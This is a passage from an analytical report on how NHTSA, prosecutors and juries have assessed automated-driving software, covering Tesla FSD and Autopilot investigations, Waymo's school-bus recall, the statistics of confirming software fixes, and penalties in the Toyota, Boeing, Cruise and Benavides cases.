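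They could criticise the design without that answer. Any classifier will sometimes be wrong, and under Uber's rules the system lost information about where an object was going when the object's label changed. The filter on Qantas Flight 72 had a comparable weakness.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions, removed the one-second pause and allowed hard braking to reduce an impact. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. Uber reported that this version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. The result shows that the sensors collected enough information to prevent the crash. But Uber ran the simulation itself, had changed several things at once, and knew about the crash when it developed the new version. Changing one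 rule at a time in the old software would have shown how much each rule mattered.

### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

NHTSA opened investigation PE24-031 in October 2024 after four crashes in which Teslas using FSD drove into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the suspected defect broadly, as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility.

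When Tesla began switching to cameras alone in 2021, it added a degradation detection system, software meant to warn the driver when camera visibility is too poor. NHTSA had narrowed the suspected defect to a failure of this software by the time it upgraded the case to engineering analysis EA26-002 on March 18, 2026.

The narrower claim is easier to test because the car's logs can show whether and when it warned the driver, whereas no rule sets how well a driver-assistance system must drive in fog. An attentive driver can see fog or glare without a warning, as Tesla could reply, but cannot see what the cameras are missing and may assume that FSD can handle the conditions because it keeps driving.

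NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, reports nine crashes, including the fatal one. In the crashes that ODI reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

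Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on June 28, 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The document that opened the engineering analysis, also called *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), extends NHTSA's concern to the updated software. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and adds six recent incidents for ODI to examine.

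There may be more crashes that nobody has connected to the problem. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying and analysing FSD crashes consistently, and the agency thinks this could have led to under-reporting. Finding the relevant crashes requires labelling the records by visibility as well as by whether FSD was on. If a company relied on the car's own software to flag fog or glare, it would miss the crashes in which the software had failed to detect those conditions. NHTSA has not said that this happened at Tesla.

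### The July 2026 information request

NASA's engineers looked for a fault in Toyota's throttle partly by examining its source code. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on July 2, asks for a description of the detection software's logic but puts much more emphasis on data and test results. Its 24 questions include requests for:

- **Training and test data:** how many examples Tesla used, how many showed fog, glare or dust, and ten randomly chosen examples of each condition that triggers the software.
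- **Errors:** how often the software was right and wrong, and the threshold it used to decide that visibility was poor.
- **Timing:** the intervals between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, the driver receiving an alert and FSD switching off.
- **The alert's design:** why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime.
- **Mileage:** the distance Teslas have covered each month in each driving mode since July 2024.
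- **False braking:** what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether this made the system miss more real hazards.

NHTSA also wants emails, test records and other material connected with a document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla submitted earlier in the investigation. The agency thinks the document is relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using only cameras. NHTSA has not published the document's contents.

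Another question lists 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Elon Musk replied to a post about the system's difficulties with fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Such statements are relevant to foreseeable misuse because a driver who believes them has less reason to take over when visibility is poor.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA has not announced a conclusion, and the engineering analysis appears to be still open.

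### Red lights and wrong-way driving

On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened PE25-012, a preliminary evaluation of traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million cars and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla drove through a red light and collided with other traffic. Other Teslas entered oncoming lanes or went straight from a turn-only lane.

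Traffic law gives investigators a standard that does not depend on the maker's specification, unlike the standard NHTSA used in the first Autopilot investigation. The rule for red lights is the same for every car, and investigators can count a violation even if nobody is hurt. NHTSA also used traffic law when it investigated Waymo's robotaxis for passing stopped school buses. Some violations are less clear-cut, such as crossing a double yellow line to get around an obstruction, so someone still has to judge which ones are dangerous.

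Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. This is unusually good evidence for learned behaviour, because it suggests that particular features of the junction trigger the error and that a test driver could reproduce it. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. Even if this worked, it would not show that FSD handles similar junctions correctly, and testing the original behaviour would now require a car with the old software and map data.

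FSD requires a supervising driver, so NHTSA is also asking whether a driver could have prevented the violations. Some of the cars had apparently stopped at the red light before moving off. A car that pulls away gently, at 2 metres per second squared, travels about 4 metres in two seconds. A driver who needs those two seconds to notice and brake will probably enter the junction, but may still stop before reaching the cross traffic. A sudden move into an oncoming lane would be harder to correct.

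In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent on December 3, NHTSA asks Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash. It also asks for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, showing what the system detected, what it planned to do and what information it gave the driver. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports.

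Tesla had until January 19, 2026, to reply, but NHTSA extended the deadline repeatedly. In January, Tesla said that keyword searches had returned many irrelevant records and that its staff still had 8,313 to read, at about 300 a day (NHTSA, 2026). It also complained of receiving three large requests in quick succession. NHTSA moved the deadline for logs and video to March 9 (NHTSA, 2026) and gave Tesla until April 13 to provide records of tests and software changes (NHTSA, 2026). On March 20, NHTSA approved a further partial extension (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026).

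The agency has not announced a finding since then. After 14 months, the case still appears to be in its first stage, the preliminary evaluation, which takes about half that long on average. NHTSA is also considering a petition about Tesla's robotaxis. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000.

Tesla withholds parts of its crash reports, which makes the problem hard for outsiders to follow. In July 2025, a Model 3 ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed the 82-year-old driver of another car. Police did not mention automation, but *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had told NHTSA the car's driver assistance was on. The public version of the report does not show whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot. The difference matters because FSD is supposed to stop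 at stop signs, whereas basic Autopilot leaves them to the driver. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same concern about redacted records.

### Measuring errors in defined conditions

Investigators who rely on failure rates need a separate rate for each kind of situation, such as driving into low sun, because an average over all conditions can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a detector checks a million road scenes for severe glare, which is present in 1,000 of them. It misses 400 of those and raises 100 false alarms elsewhere. It is right in 99.95% of all scenes but misses 40% of those with severe glare. NHTSA could not find a problem like this without the separate error counts it requested from Tesla.

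Showing that a system is bad takes far fewer tests than showing that it is good. If a detector misses ten out of 100 independent glare scenes, its true miss rate is probably between 5% and 18%, which is high enough to cause concern. A detector that makes no errors in *n* independent tests could still have an error rate of up to about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that it misses fewer than one scene in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 independent tests without a miss. Thousands of video frames from the same foggy drive would not count as thousands of independent tests.

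Choosing the scenes is harder. Fog varies in density, and glare depends on the sun's angle, the road surface and the camera. If investigators choose only the worst cases, the maker can say that drivers rarely meet them. The maker's own test set may leave out the situations that the maker overlooked in training. A reasonable compromise is to build tests around known crashes, vary the conditions gradually, and use fleet data to estimate how common those conditions are.

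Even with a reliable error rate, investigators would still have to decide how many errors make a defect. Nine known crashes among 3.2 million cars is one per 356,000, far below the rate of broken wheels in the 1975 case. But most of those cars may seldom have used FSD in thick fog or severe glare. NHTSA's case would be much stronger if it could show that the software often fails in those conditions.

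### Measuring warning times

A driver-assistance system can make mistakes without causing harm if the driver has time to correct them. Investigators can measure that time from the logs and compare it with how long people take to respond. At highway speed, a warning that comes one second before a collision is of little use.

It is harder to say how much time is enough, because a driver watching the road may need only a second or two, while one who has come to trust the automation may need longer to understand what is wrong. The 2024 change to Tesla's alert could also have made a timely warning easier to miss. But drivers may start to ignore earlier and louder alerts if most are unnecessary.

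Sometimes the system gives no warning because it fails to detect its own error. A car that misreads a red light as green, for example, will drive on without alerting the driver. In those cases, investigators have to measure how long the driver had between the car's first visible mistake and the last moment when braking or steering could have helped. The timelines NHTSA requested should make this possible if Tesla's records are detailed enough.

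### Comparing the system with other cars and with people

A comparison can show that a better result was possible. In the Tempe crash, Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's own software was driving. For the investigation, Volvo simulated how that braking would have responded, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a good result, but the margin is large enough to suggest that existing technology could have prevented her death.

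FSD is harder to compare with other products because it drives on city streets, where many driver-assistance systems do not attempt to handle junctions. Those systems therefore cannot make mistakes such as turning left into the wrong lane. Robotaxis do attempt these manoeuvres, but they generally have more sensors and restrict where they operate. The fairest test would put several systems through the same scenes and count a refusal to drive separately from a mistake.

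Investigators can also compare an automated system with a human driver. Police in Tempe drove the Uber car slowly towards an officer who was standing near the crash site in dark clothing, and the driver could see her from 637 feet away. The driver knew where to look, so the test does not show what an ordinary driver would have noticed at 45 mph. The NTSB found that nothing had blocked the operator's view during the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, and concluded that the operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact if she had been watching the road.

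Crash rates allow a broader comparison, but they reflect the driver as well as the software. A low crash rate with FSD on may mean that drivers are correcting many of its mistakes. Counting their interventions would help, although people also take over when the car has done nothing wrong. As with Autopilot, a good overall crash rate would not rule out a defect, such as repeatedly running red lights at junctions that almost any attentive driver would handle correctly.

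## Whether a software update cures a defect

After a recall, investigators need error rates again to find out whether the fix worked. For a mechanical fault, a dealer installs a new part, which engineers can test on a bench and which then stays in the car. The slow step is getting owners to bring their cars in, which an over-the-air update avoids. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that by January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars in its Autopilot recall, or nearly 99%.

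Checking the repair is the harder step with software. The maker writes and tests the update and does not need NHTSA's approval before releasing it. A later release can change the same behaviour before anyone outside the company has checked the first fix.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

In Texas and other states, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo robotaxi going around such a bus. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left past the stop arm. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17 (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

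Waymo's engineers identified one cause that month. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's account. The software had features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and these had not caused problems at school buses before. Then a release dated August 20, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could determine that the car was in the bus's way and make it drive on.

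Waymo decided on October 30 to issue a fix and installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. It filed the recall on December 10. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The update also changed other aspects of how the cars behaved around school buses, so comparing the record before and after the update cannot isolate the effect of the main repair.

The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars as of late November. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that five of them came after Waymo told the district on November 5 that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars may still have been running the old software. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports another violation on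 December 1, after Waymo had told the district on November 17 that it had fixed the problem. That violation is stronger evidence. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the count at 24 by mid-January.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, saying it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. But it has restricted service because of other faults. In 2026 it limited operations in bad weather while it developed a fix for cars that drove into standing water, according to NHTSA's (2026) acknowledgement of the recall. It also restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes of problems around construction zones, according to NHTSA's record of a later recall. A robotaxi company can therefore limit the danger before it has a proven repair,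 which is much harder for a carmaker that has sold its cars to the public.

### A fault the update did not cover

One of the January violations had a cause that the recall report does not mention. On January 12, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

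Whether the November update cured the defect therefore depends on how one defines the defect. If the defect was that the software wrongly determined that the car was blocking the bus, the update may have worked, and the January 12 incident was a separate problem. The update did not cure the defect if it is defined as Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses. This broader definition makes more sense for a safety regulator, because the danger to a child is the same whatever the cause. NHTSA had already asked Waymo about the role of remote assistants on December 3, a week before the company filed its recall.

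Five other vehicles passed the same bus on January 12, which gives some support to Waymo's argument that human drivers often do worse. Shepardson (2026) quotes the company as "confident that our safety performance around school buses is superior to human drivers." Even if that is true, it does not show whether the recall worked. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, criticised Waymo for exposing children to avoidable danger after at least two failed fixes.

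On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its preliminary evaluation with a recall query, RQ26-006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles and will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the agency marked the total number as confidential, and quotes Waymo's reply that it has made "significant improvements" and has "received no citations since March."

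Both statements could be true. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and NHTSA's evaluation continued for almost a year afterwards, so most of the incidents could fall in the later period even if they had become less frequent. The incidents could also have continued through the winter and then stopped because of further changes, in which case Waymo may have solved the problem, but not with the update it described in the recall. The Verge (2026) reported that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in early 2026 that the company was developing more fixes and had already added some to its software.

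### How much driving shows that a fix worked

If incidents happen independently at a steady rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *m* miles is e^(−*rm*). That chance falls to 5% when *rm* reaches about 3. So a fleet has to drive about three times the old average distance between incidents without having one before there is good evidence that the rate has fallen at all.

Suppose a fault used to cause one incident every million miles, and the fleet drives a million miles a month. The table gives the distance needed for 95% confidence:

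| Incidents since the fix | Miles needed to show that the rate fell | Miles needed to show that it fell by at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 30 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 47 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 63 million |

It takes at least three months to show any improvement and at least two and a half years to show a 90% improvement. For a fault that kills someone once every 100 million miles, the shortest distance in the table becomes 300 million miles.

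Now suppose the maker releases new software every month, so each version covers only a million miles. Even if the fix did nothing, there would be a 37% chance of a month without an incident. If a new version doubled the incident rate, the chance would still be 14%.

Investigators could add up the miles driven on several versions, but the total would be weak evidence about the latest version unless the changes between them had no effect on the fault. That assumption is risky because a change to one part of the software can make another part misbehave, as happened in Waymo's August release.

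To learn sooner whether an update fixed a defect, a maker can run every new version on recordings of the old failures, though this tests only situations that have already occurred. Investigators can also count a warning sign that occurs more often than the failure and so takes fewer miles to measure, such as a car starting to move while a school bus's stop arm is still out, even if the car stops again before passing the bus.

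The school-bus violations were frequent enough to test the fix quickly. Austin had been recording about 1.5 a week, so two school weeks without one would have been good evidence of improvement. The count rose by five in the eight weeks after November 20. Schools were on holiday for about three of those weeks, so the old rate would have produced seven or eight violations. Even at that rate, there was about a one in four chance of seeing five or fewer. The November update did not end the violations, and these figures do not establish that it reduced their rate.

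The same arithmetic strengthens Waymo's reply. There were roughly 20 school weeks from the end of March to early November, and the old Austin rate would have produced about 30 violations in that time. If there were no violations, the rate had almost certainly fallen by around 90% or more. However, Waymo referred to citations, and a car can pass a bus without getting one. The result would also be an average across all the software versions in use over those months, so it may not apply to the next release.

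In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and for details of every related software change since March 2020. Investigators could use that information to calculate a violation rate for each software version, which would be much better evidence than incident counts before and after a single date.

### The Autopilot remedy

The Autopilot recall is harder to evaluate because its alerts, checks and suspensions were meant to change how drivers behave. NHTSA opened recall query RQ24-009 on April 25, 2024, to examine whether these measures were adequate.

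NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives three reasons for doubt:

- The agency knew of 20 crashes in updated cars that fitted the patterns from its first investigation. None of the 20 reports listed an injury.
- Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and a driver could easily reverse it.
- Tesla had sent out other updates that seemed to address the same concerns but were not part of the recall.

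The 20 crashes do not show whether the remedy helped, since NHTSA gave no mileage for the updated cars and had not expected any remedy to prevent every crash. A more basic weakness is that the setting is optional. Drivers who trust Autopilot too much most need the safeguard, but they have little reason to turn it on.

NHTSA also tested updated cars and was "unable to identify a difference" in when driver warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). This is the strongest evidence against the remedy, because many drivers in the original crashes had received no warning until it was too late. But larger alerts and the threat of suspension might have made some drivers more attentive, which the test could not measure.

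Comparing crash rates per mile of Autopilot use in cars with and without the update would give better evidence. But nearly every car received the update, so few cars without it are left to compare, and any change in the crash rate over time could reflect later updates or different driving habits. NHTSA has not announced a conclusion, and the query appears to be still open more than two and a half years after it began.

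The agency has accepted other software fixes. In June 2026 it closed an investigation of power steering failures in about 376,000 Model 3s and Model Ys because Tesla's over-the-air recall update had solved the problem, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *美国结束37.6万辆特斯拉转向调查，召回后问题解决* (2026). A power steering failure is easier to detect than a driver's inattention.

### Updates without a recall

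NHTSA and Tesla have disagreed about unreported updates since at least October 2021, when the agency asked why Tesla had not filed a recall for its emergency-lights update. A maker must report a safety defect even when it can repair the defect with a download. But the maker makes the initial decision about whether an update repairs a defect or merely improves the product. It has reasons to call the update an improvement, since a recall brings bad publicity and may help people suing the company.

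NHTSA raised the issue again in RQ24-009. One of the separate updates was meant to reduce crashes on slippery roads, and the agency had received reports of six crashes in such conditions after Tesla released it. NHTSA asked why Tesla had not treated updates like this as remedies for a safety defect.

Tesla's position is easier to defend for some updates than for others. An update can make a car safer even if the earlier version wasn't defective, and if every improvement required a recall, makers might release fewer updates or release them later. Tesla's 2022 updates for phantom braking and its six Smart Summon updates addressed problems that NHTSA later stopped investigating because they had caused little harm. The slippery-road update is a harder case, because 145 of the crashes behind the Autopilot recall involved cars leaving their lanes on slippery roads.

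A recall would add useful information even when every car already has the new software, because the maker has to describe the fault publicly, identify the affected versions and usually report how many vehicles it has repaired. In its investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, NHTSA (2026) had to ask how many Teslas had received an update to the detection software and which cars could run it.

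Waymo's recall shows that reporting a software fix as a recall can take little work. The company owned all the cars, so it had no owners to notify, and its report was four pages long. On December 2, 15 days after Waymo finished installing the fix, its Safety Board decided to file the report. Without the report, NHTSA could still have investigated the later violations, but it would not have had Waymo's written account of the fault and the repair to compare them with.

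## What prosecutors, juries and state regulators have penalised

A carmaker usually has to repair a defective car, but it can also face criminal charges if it misleads a regulator about the defect. In the best-known US cases, prosecutors and state regulators have mostly punished companies for what they told officials and customers, and have seldom judged what the software did. Civil juries are the main exception. One judged Toyota's throttle software in the Bookout case, and in 2025 another found Tesla partly to blame for a fatal Autopilot crash.

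### Toyota's floor mats and sticking pedals

In March 2014, federal prosecutors in New York charged Toyota with wire fraud. The company admitted that it had misled consumers about two mechanical causes of unintended acceleration and agreed to pay $1.2 billion. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors would drop the case after three years if Toyota kept to the terms.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation*, a Toyota study found in 2007 that the design of certain models made floor mats more likely to trap the accelerator. NHTSA was investigating the problem at the time, but Toyota withheld the results and negotiated a recall of 55,000 mats and no cars. After a family died in a runaway Lexus in August 2009, Toyota recalled eight models and assured the public that it had addressed the "root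 cause". The recall did not include the Corolla, although Toyota's engineers had already given it their lowest rating for trapped pedals.

Toyota also hid the sticking pedals. It had changed the pedal design for new cars in Europe and ordered the same change in the United States. In October 2009 it cancelled the American change to keep NHTSA from learning of the problem, and told staff to pass on the cancellation without writing anything down. In 2010 it gave Congress a timeline in which it appeared to have discovered the problem in October 2009, although its engineers had reproduced it in September.

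Prosecutors could make this case by comparing dated statements with dated test results. They did not have to explain any particular crash, and nobody disputed that the mats and pedals were dangerous, because Toyota had since recalled the cars. NHTSA had separately imposed civil penalties of more than $66 million.

The settlement did not cover the electronics. Sean Kane, president of Safety Research & Strategies (2014), complained that the government had focused only on the "narrow areas" of mats and pedals. He was right, but prosecutors had no comparable evidence about the software, and a company is lying about a fault only if it knows the fault exists.

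The U.S. Department of Justice's 2014 agreement, *Toyota Motor Corporation*, required Toyota to hire a monitor to review how the company checked its public safety statements, shared accident information with its engineers and wrote technical reports from the field. But the monitor had no authority to review whether Toyota's decisions under vehicle safety law were correct.

Judge William Pauley approved the deal the next day. He said the case showed that "corporate fraud can kill" and urged prosecutors to pursue the individuals responsible, according to the Associated Press (2014). The penalty was 400 times the $3 million the Bookout jury had awarded five months earlier, but that award compensated one driver and one family, while the fraud had affected customers nationwide.

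### Boeing and the pilot-training group

The criminal case against Boeing was also based on a narrow statement. Separate groups within the FAA decide whether an airliner is airworthy and how much training its pilots need. Boeing wanted the training group to require no more than "Level B", which pilots of the previous 737 could complete on a tablet in a few hours. A higher level could have required them to train in flight simulators.

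The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) records the facts Boeing admitted. In 2015 Boeing staff told the FAA's training group that MCAS could activate only in a sharp turn at high speed, between about Mach 0.6 and 0.8. Boeing later extended the range down to Mach 0.2, which covers flight around take-off and landing. It told the FAA staff who judged airworthiness about the change, but not the training group.

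In November 2016, one of Boeing's technical pilots saw MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a fellow pilot, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing admitted that the two pilots then deliberately withheld the change. Two months later, a Boeing employee emailed the training group asking it to "Delete MCAS" from its report on the aircraft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's charge.

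Boeing's offence was therefore concealing from one part of the FAA something it had disclosed to another. Prosecutors did not have to prove that relying on one sensor was unreasonable, or that Boeing had rated the hazard too low. A criminal case about the design would have been much harder, because Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines.

Boeing settled twice. The second settlement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), followed a finding that the company had broken the first.

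| Payment | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million |
| Compensation to airlines for the grounding | $1.77 billion | None |
| Compensation to the families of those who died | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Spending on compliance, quality and safety | No set sum | At least $455 million |

Airlines were due about 70% of the $2.5 billion in the first agreement, and Boeing could deduct what it had already paid them. Prosecutors based the criminal penalty on what the deception was worth to Boeing, rather than on how dangerous MCAS was. They started from the $243.6 million that Boeing had estimated simulator training would cost, and sentencing guidelines allowed a fine of one to two times that sum. The first agreement used the minimum, and the second raised the total to the maximum.

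The 2025 compensation comes to about $1.3 million for each of the 346 people killed. Families could still sue, and in August 2026 a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer who died on Flight 302 (Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

### An acquittal, a rejected plea and a dismissal

Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX, was the only employee to face criminal charges. Prosecutors accused him of misleading the FAA about the training pilots would need. In March 2022 a jury took less than two hours to acquit him of four counts of wire fraud, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. One juror told reporters the problem looked more like a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication" (Flying).

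The case against the company took longer to end. In May 2024, prosecutors determined that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of an independent monitor. The 2025 agreement dropped the guilty plea and let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant.

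O'Connor thought this was worse. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he agreed with families who objected that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability". He also called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive had signed a confession to every element of the charge. He still dismissed the case on November 6, 2025, because a judge may not refuse a dismissal merely for disagreeing with prosecutors about the public interest.

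Some of the families appealed. On March 31, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had respected the families' right to consultation and that the court had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. The court refused a rehearing on May 22, and its decision took effect on June 18, according to the case history in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing has not been convicted of the crime it admitted.

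Of these rulings, O'Connor's in October 2022 came closest to addressing the cause of the crashes. He held that relatives of the dead counted as crime victims because the conspiracy had directly harmed them. This linked the deaths to the deception without requiring him to decide whether MCAS was defective. The Fifth Circuit's opinion attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS, which matches the charge but leaves out MCAS's reliance on a single sensor.

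### Cruise's missing detail

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over without detecting her underneath, dragging her more than 20 feet, according to Local News Matters' *Cruise fined 500k for filing false report about driverless car* (2024).

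Cruise told NHTSA about the collision but left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*). Two months later the company admitted giving the agency a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. It paid $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement (U.S. Department of Justice, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

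The omission concealed the pull-over manoeuvre, the part of the event for which the software was most clearly responsible. A human driver had caused the first impact, and the robotaxi may have had little chance to avoid the second. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision but terrible when someone is under the car, so the important engineering question was how the software distinguished these situations, and neither penalty required an answer.

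The suspension of its licence hurt Cruise far more than the $2 million in fines. Fortune's *GM facing Justice Department investigation* (2024) reports that California suspended the company's permission to run driverless cars, and that Cruise replaced its leaders and cut about a quarter of its staff. The suspension is harder than the fines to classify as a penalty for deception, because regulators were responding to the crash as well as to Cruise's account of it.

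### California and the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, brought a case against Tesla over its marketing rather than a crash. It argued that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misled buyers about systems that a driver must supervise. An administrative law judge agreed after a five-day hearing in 2025, and the DMV adopted the judge's decision on December 16 (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

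The judge wrote that the name "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports Tesla's defence that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016. The DMV's delay in acting is embarrassing, but it does not make the names clearer to buyers.

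The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave the company 60 days to correct its marketing. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise it, and it then stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. In February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend Tesla's licences (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)).

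Tesla could satisfy the DMV without changing any software. Better wording may still make driving safer, because NHTSA had treated the name "Autopilot" as one reason drivers trusted the system too much. But drivers who bought their cars years ago have already formed their expectations, and the new marketing doesn't improve the car's checks on whether they are watching the road.

### Why prosecutors charged the Tempe operator and not Uber

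Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and prosecutors had no obvious lie by the company to pursue. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the decision to neighbouring Yavapai County because its prosecutors had once worked with Uber on a campaign. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Wamsley, in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*).

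The office sent the case of the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, back to the police. It thought the video of the collision probably did not show events accurately, and recommended that an expert establish what she would or should have seen that night (ABC15). Police had already called the crash "entirely avoidable" (Insurance Journal). Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

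The published part of the county's letter does not explain why Uber bore no liability, but the evidence against Vasquez was much simpler. Her one task was to watch the road, and her phone showed that she had been streaming television instead. To make a case against Uber, prosecutors would have had to show that the company's decisions about classification, braking and supervision were criminally careless and had caused the death, even though it had put a person in the car to catch the software's mistakes. They also made their decision eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's poor risk assessment. Those findings might not have supported a conviction, but they would have made it harder to justify saying there was "no basis" for liability.

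### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can find fault with the design more easily than a criminal jury can, because the standard of proof is lower and it can blame both the driver and the maker.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and injured her companion, Dillon Angulo.

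In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla must pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums are Tesla's 33% share of the compensatory damages, which implies that the jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it.

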